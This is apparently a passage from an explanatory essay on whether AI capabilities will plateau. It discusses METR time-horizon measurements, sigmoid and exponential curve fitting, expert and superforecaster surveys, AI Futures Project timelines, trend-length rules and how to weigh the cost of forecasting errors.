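Ge and colleagues said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are. The failure of their implied ceiling does not refute that point, and it shows how unreliable a sigmoid fitted early can be. A later version for the machine learning conference ICML, *Position*, makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

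Their more detailed model was harder to test because its forecast stayed close to METR's original exponential until July 2026, by which time the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a general plateau in mid-2026.

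Models did less well on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Progress could therefore level off at different points for different kinds of work. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues looked for a separate plateau on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or changing conditions, and found none. But none of their tasks scored above 8 on a 16-point messiness scale, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

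### Inflection points and the choice of scale

A logistic curve has an inflection point when the vertical axis shows hours, but not when it shows the logarithm of hours. The logarithm of h is

log K − log(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

and its slope falls steadily from the beginning, with nothing special happening at t₀. The ceiling survives the change of scale, because if h cannot exceed K, its logarithm cannot exceed log K.

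Whether progress is "exponential" also depends on the measure. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is the logarithm of a measure based on the odds of winning, and the same programs have improved exponentially on that underlying measure.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also reflect unequal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If models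 improved steadily, their horizons would grow quickly through the easier range and then more slowly, and a forecaster could mistake the slowdown for an approaching ceiling.

This measure may not have a finite ceiling. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system would have an infinite 50% horizon if it could do every task a human expert can do, at any length, at least half the time. Ord cautions that an infinite horizon would not show that a system was as intelligent as a person, because the system might lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, which METR's tasks do not test. The horizon could therefore grow without limit while other abilities levelled off.

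### Stacked sigmoids

A series of methods that each level off can add up to exponential growth. Suppose each new method multiplies the time horizon by ten over two years and then stops helping. Starting from one minute, three methods in succession raise the horizon to 10, 100 and then 1,000 minutes over six years, doubling it about every seven months. Two years later, the horizon will be 10,000 minutes if a fourth method follows and still 1,000 if none does, but the first six years of data are the same in both cases.

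Ge and colleagues prove a related result about a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection, every sigmoid grows exponentially, and the product grows as e^(kx), where x is time. The growth rate falls by about one at each inflection. With three sigmoids, one for each technology, it falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. Growth from existing technologies therefore slows, and exponential growth continues only if new ones keep arriving. Ge and colleagues say that curve fitting can't tell us whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that this is a question for experts in the field.

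Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the air speed record as the product of three or four generations of technology. A ceiling fitted to one generation could have been correct for that technology but wrong for the record.

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted the sum of several logistic curves to the cumulative numbers of well-known AI systems and research papers. They concluded that the current wave of AI was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental innovation. However, the number of papers could level off while models kept improving, or keep rising after models had stopped improving. Their main data ended in 2023, just before the supposed peak in growth.

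A slowdown can also be a return to an older trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, estimates that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. A fall from tenfold to threefold growth would look like the top of a sigmoid, although horizons would still be doubling about every seven or eight months.

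### Growth equations with a limit

Ord writes exponential growth in an ability A as dA/dt = kA, which means that the rate of improvement is proportional to the current level. Subtracting a small term gives the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

More generally, capability A grows at a rate f(A) − g(A), where f is the effect of whatever drives progress and g is the effect of whatever holds it back. Growth stops at the level where f and g are equal. If g has been negligible at every level so far, we can estimate only f from past progress, so we cannot use it to find that level.

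Ord lists several possible sources of a ceiling, including the limits of intelligence itself, the resources available in the solar system, silicon chips, neural networks and training data. Progress could also stop earlier because of shortcomings in the AI system that starts the process.

He is mainly interested in what happens when AI systems help to build their successors. The important quantity is the generation time, or how long one round of improvement takes. As AI takes over more of the research, each round could get shorter, and growth would be faster than exponential. But training runs and experiments take some minimum time. Once the rounds could get no shorter, a fixed percentage gain per round would make growth exponential again, at a much higher rate. Growth would then slow as progress approached the ceiling, as it does at the top of a logistic curve.

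In this scenario, a long acceleration comes before the plateau, and the faster the growth, the less time there is to see the plateau coming. Suppose each round improves A by 50%. With two rounds a year, A grows 2.25-fold annually and takes about eight and a half years to go from a thousandth of its ceiling to half of it. With twelve rounds a year, A grows about 130-fold annually, and the same rise takes 17 months.

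Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data for this kind of acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share.

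METR also studied what might hold progress back, which a fitted curve cannot show. It found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Outsiders cannot properly check this finding, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR said that it was not confident in the conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

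## How forecasters reason when the limit is unknown

Most plans for AI extend beyond the 12 months METR considered. For longer periods, forecasters collect probabilities from many people, combine several models, or reason from how earlier trends ended. These methods can show how much a forecast depends on assumptions about a ceiling, though they can't locate one.

### What forecasters expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026, including predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90%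 of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

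The experts' date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so it doesn't mean an even chance of AGI by 2050. Someone who held all of the median views would put the chance at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The 20% chance of no arrival this century includes the possibility that a war, a ban or a disagreement among the panellists prevents the vote, so it isn't an estimate of a technical ceiling.

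Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts settled every disagreement, their forecasts would still have wide ranges.

The wording of a question can also change what an answer means. An early LEAP survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. An answer of 25% for rapid progress could come from someone certain that a quarter of the panel would choose it, or from someone who saw a one-in-four chance that everybody would. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to this question and to how advanced AI was in the "slow" scenario.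 The Forecasting Research Institute later revised the wording, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Dates from different forecasters may also refer to different events. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, one long-running question about general AI requires the system to assemble a model car. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so slow progress in robotics could delay the Metaculus date without affecting LEAP's.

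### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, makes much earlier forecasts. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would value so highly for programming that it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simple way to estimate its arrival. It starts with "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

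months remaining = T · log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

T is the doubling time in months, U_now is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were 5 months for T, 2 for U_now and 20 for U_AC. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which he derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the wait falls to 15 months. He suspected that the staff overestimate their uplift.

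The AI Futures Project also builds an assumption about the ceiling into its full model. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve with an asymptote above 100%, so AI eventually does them all. An asymptote of exactly 100% would always leave some important tasks that people do better, which the group considers unrealistic. That may be right, but because it is an assumption of the model, the model can't provide evidence for it.

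The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). On 10 November, after METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, the group moved its dates earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo had previously given an even chance of such a system arriving before 2029.

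The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so none of these dates applies if governments intervene or companies agree to wait. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Much of the evidence behind the November change is secret, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much".

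The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives a range of possible futures, from a plateau to rapid acceleration, with no single date. The year before, three of its contributors, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), had leaned towards continued gains. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they pointed out that reasoning models had improved largely without bigger training runs, and took this as a sign that developers still had clever techniques to find. The inference is reasonable, though developers may have found the easiest techniques first.

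### How the forecasts have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about long-term threats to humanity and related short-term events. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance.

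The same people were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their mistake about AI was therefore not part of a general tendency to underestimate technology.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slowly changing quantities, which favored both rules.

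Experts in the LEAP survey continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That score came from solving only five of 15 problems, and earlier models had together solved three. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

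Other results suggest the same thing. In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best model to be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, before the survey ended.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody has formally validated the result. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

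He traces part of his error to reading low scores on the wrong scale. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem double every year, and its score rises from 2% to about 4% in the first year. Extending that increase in a straight line gives a score of 14% after six years, but the actual score will be about 57%.

Todd scored his own forecasts, and his examples are mostly about technical progress and revenue. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. In a separate survey of predictions for 2025, forecasters as a group were about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

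Moving every date earlier in response to this record assumes that forecasters will keep making the same mistake. If progress stopped, the corrected forecasts would be further off than the originals. We also can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. Among the 2022 forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks.

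### Spreading probability over several ceilings

Curves fitted early cannot identify a ceiling, so a forecaster can keep several curves and give each a probability. The next table uses the three hypothetical model families from earlier, which all have a time horizon of 12 hours today. The starting probabilities are invented.

| Ceiling | Starting probability | Horizon in one year | Probability after a measurement of 90 hours | Horizon in three years |
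| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 hours | 30% | 56 hours | 18% | 118 hours |
| 12,000 hours | 30% | 95 hours | 35% | 4,066 hours |
| None | 40% | 96 hours | 47% | 6,144 hours |

The average forecast for three years' time is about 3,700 hours, which none of the three curves predicts. A more useful forecast is a 70% chance that the horizon will be longer than a working month (167 hours).

The fourth column shows how a year of evidence would change the probabilities if measurements are typically off by a factor of 1.5. A result of 90 hours is about half as likely under the lowest ceiling as under either alternative, so by Bayes' rule that ceiling's probability falls from 30% to 18%. The measurement barely changes the relative probabilities of a 12,000-hour ceiling and no ceiling, because those two curves are still close together.

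A forecaster can list possible ceilings and state how much weight each one gets, but the weights are still a matter of judgement and the list may leave out the true ceiling. The AI Futures Project combines forecasts from three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, and then adjusts for factors its model might leave out. In August, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. He also lowered the chance of one by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

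The AI Futures Project explained in reply to a reader that the remaining probability stretches over many years because growth in compute and human labour will slow over time. If developers miss a milestone while their budgets are growing quickly, they may take much longer to reach it afterwards.

### Past technologies as a reference class

Forecasters can also choose the weights by looking at how often similar technologies levelled off, and when. Airliners have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s, largely because flying faster burns too much fuel. Computing power per dollar, by contrast, has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to Genewein and colleagues. Chess programs passed the human world champion in 1997 and kept improving.

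A forecast based on past technologies depends on which ones count as similar to AI. A forecaster who classes AI with transport will expect cost to impose a plateau, while one who classes it with game-playing programs will expect it to pass human ability without slowing. Both choices are defensible, and forecasters can easily pick the class that supports what they already believe. Lists of famous technologies also leave out most that stalled early, since few people remember them.

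Whether a technology appears to have plateaued can depend on how it is measured. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, and total computing power kept growing. A forecaster would therefore record a plateau in clock speed but not in computing per dollar.

Reference classes are most useful when the forecaster picks several before looking at the results and chooses a measure that people care about. They are good evidence that technologies can level off for economic reasons long before they reach a physical limit, but they can't show how far a particular technology is from that point.

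### Rules based on how long a trend has lasted

Some rules need only the length of the trend so far. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession treats each doubling as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by giving every possible value of that chance equal weight. After n successes in a row, the probability of m more in a row is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After eight doublings, the probability of a ninth is 9/10, and the probability of eight more is 9/17, or 53%. This is higher than 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, which is 43%, because each further success would raise the estimate for the next one.

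The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar answer in 1993 with a different argument. If someone observes a trend at a random moment, the fraction of its total duration that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that the trend will continue for at least k times its present age is then 1/(1 + k), which is one half for k = 1. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that it had an even chance of lasting between another 2⅔ and 24 years. It fell 20 years after his visit, within that range.

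METR's trend starts with GPT-2 in 2019, so it is about seven years old. Under Gott's rule, it has an even chance of lasting at least seven more years. The 95% interval runs from about two months to about 270 years. This range doesn't overstate what we know, but it is too wide to help much with planning a budget.

The two rules nearly agree when Laplace's trials are short. If we divide the eight doublings into 80 smaller steps, the chance of another 80 steps is 81/161, or just over 50%. The choice of prior can matter more than the length of the trials. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative to Laplace's, gives more weight to chances of success near 0 and 1, and puts the probability of eight more doublings at 71%.

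A more serious problem is that doublings are not independent trials. One cause, such as a rapid increase in spending, can produce several in a row and then end, which would stop all the later ones together. The trials also change. The early doublings in AI took cheap training runs, while later ones may need runs that cost billions of dollars, so eight successes on small budgets are weak evidence of the chance of success when money runs short. A failure may also be temporary. The loss of OpenAI's base models, for example, began falling again in 2026 after years of little change.

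Gott's assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people start asking how long a trend will last when it has become impressive or worrying. The estimate changes depending on whether the trend is measured in years or doublings. Suppose a trend produced ten doublings in its first six years and six more in the last two. Measured in years, it has an even chance of lasting eight more, which is enough for 24 doublings at the current pace. Measured in doublings, it has an even chance of producing 16 more, which would take just over five years.

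Both rules work best as a check on overconfidence, because they make it hard to justify near certainty that a trend will soon end or that it will double its length. A forecaster who knows anything about costs or methods should usually prefer that information to either rule.

### Taking "no known ceiling" to mean "no ceiling"

People who expect continued gains can defend more of this inference than critics usually allow. Failing to find a limit is evidence against one if a search would probably have found it. Developers have strong reasons to look for limits before spending billions of dollars, and critics have publicly named several that models later passed. In the mixture, for example, a year of fast growth cut the probability of a low ceiling by two-fifths.

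Growth barely slows while a limit is still far off, so the absence of a known ceiling is evidence against limits close to today's models but almost no evidence about distant ones. It also gives no assurance about budgets.

### Taking human level or today's best score as the stopping point

The strongest argument for a plateau near human level is that models learn mainly from human work. Examples become scarce at the limit of what people can do, and so do people who can judge whether a new answer is right. This may well slow progress in subjects such as philosophy or management, which have no automatic checks.

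The shortage matters less where a program can check the answers. Even a model that learns by imitation may exceed the level of any one person, because its training text contains the knowledge of specialists in thousands of fields. "Human level" also covers a wide range. A chess program that could beat most club players would still be far weaker than the world champion.

Forecasting is a good test of the idea now because AI systems have only just reached the level of the best human forecasters. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark.

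Other evidence is less favourable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that professional forecasters still lead individual bots on another leaderboard. It also questions claims based on past events, because information about the outcome can leak into the test. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares the tournament wins to exhibition results, though its author now thinks AI agents are close to the level of skilled people and not near their own ceiling.

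AI might stop near human level at forecasting because some events may be too chaotic for anyone to predict better, however intelligent. In a 2010 study, Daniel Reeves and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. A plateau caused by this unpredictability would be a limit of the task, and would not limit how well the same models could write software.

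Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the chance of AI going far beyond the best people at about 70%. The essay points out that sports leagues try to keep matches unpredictable, so small gains in accuracy may represent a lot of skill. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on which side was at home improved its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Using a prediction market added another 0.4, half as much as the teams' records had.

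Today's best score is an even weaker candidate for a limit, because it depends on when the forecaster looks. In LEAP, models reached the experts' 2030 forecast for hard programming problems within a few weeks.

### Making forecasts more useful

Forecasters can separate what a developer does from what its models then achieve. For instance, they might give one probability that a company will use ten times more training compute by 2028 and another for the abilities that would follow. If the prediction fails, they can check whether the company used less compute than expected or the added compute improved the models less than expected. In a pilot survey, METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters for predictions under several hypothetical results of this kind.

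Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily show cause and effect. Companies that buy the most compute may also have the best researchers. Their models could then be better even if the extra compute contributed little, and another company that bought the same chips might improve its models less than it expected.

Test results are more informative when testers report them as lower bounds, together with the prompts, tools and number of attempts. If a model is too capable for a test to measure, "at least 16 hours" describes it better than an exact number. Forecasts also depend on the required reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 models will have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the work is easy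 to check and needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the forecast falls to tasks that take people hours or days. Either figure could mislead a reader who applied it to all work.

Forecasters can also say in advance what would persuade them that progress had levelled off. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) gave an 80% chance that the amount of text leading models could process at once would stay around a million tokens. Understanding AI expected a plateau in this one feature but still expected the models to become more capable.

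A sign of a more general plateau would have to come from tests on which models still score well below the maximum. It should also appear at several developers after they had substantially increased compute and tried different training methods. Suppose a forecaster thinks such a sign has a 60% chance of appearing within two years if a plateau has begun, and a 10% chance if it hasn't. If the forecaster starts with a 20% probability of a plateau, seeing the sign should raise that probability to 60%, and not seeing it should lower the probability to 10%. If the two sides don't agree on numbers beforehand, each could explain away the result.

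Testers who look only for signs named in advance can still miss abilities that nobody has thought of, such as those OpenAI expects at its next levels of loss. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who gives a fixed list of what AI will do is starting from a bad premise. Testers can partly make up for this by keeping sets of unsolved problems to give every new model and by letting specialists from many fields explore without a script. They should also repeat tasks on which every earlier model scored zero. Even then, someone else may notice a new ability first.

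### Weighing the cost of being wrong

The right decision depends on the stakes as well as the forecast, because wrongly acting and wrongly holding back rarely do equal harm. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss if models gained a dangerous ability next year. It is worth taking if the chance of their gaining that ability is above 2%. Now suppose a company is considering a $10 billion data centre that will be worth $14 billion if progress continues and $4 billion if it stops. It should build only if the chance of continued progress is above 60%. Someone who put both chances at 30% should take the precaution and not build the data centre.

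Median dates are particularly poor guides to such decisions. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth may be exponential or faster, uncertainty widens so quickly that the median may not be very informative. A government might have good reason to prepare for a 10% chance that something happens decades before most forecasters expect it. Mowshowitz would reject any plan that fails if the crucial events come in 2027, as well as any that fails if they come later.

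The effects of AI would keep growing even if its abilities plateaued. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient methods could cut the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Competition could still force people to pay for the newest models in fields such as computer security. But even a government certain that no one would ever build better models than today's would have to plan for far more people being able to afford what only the richest companies can do now.
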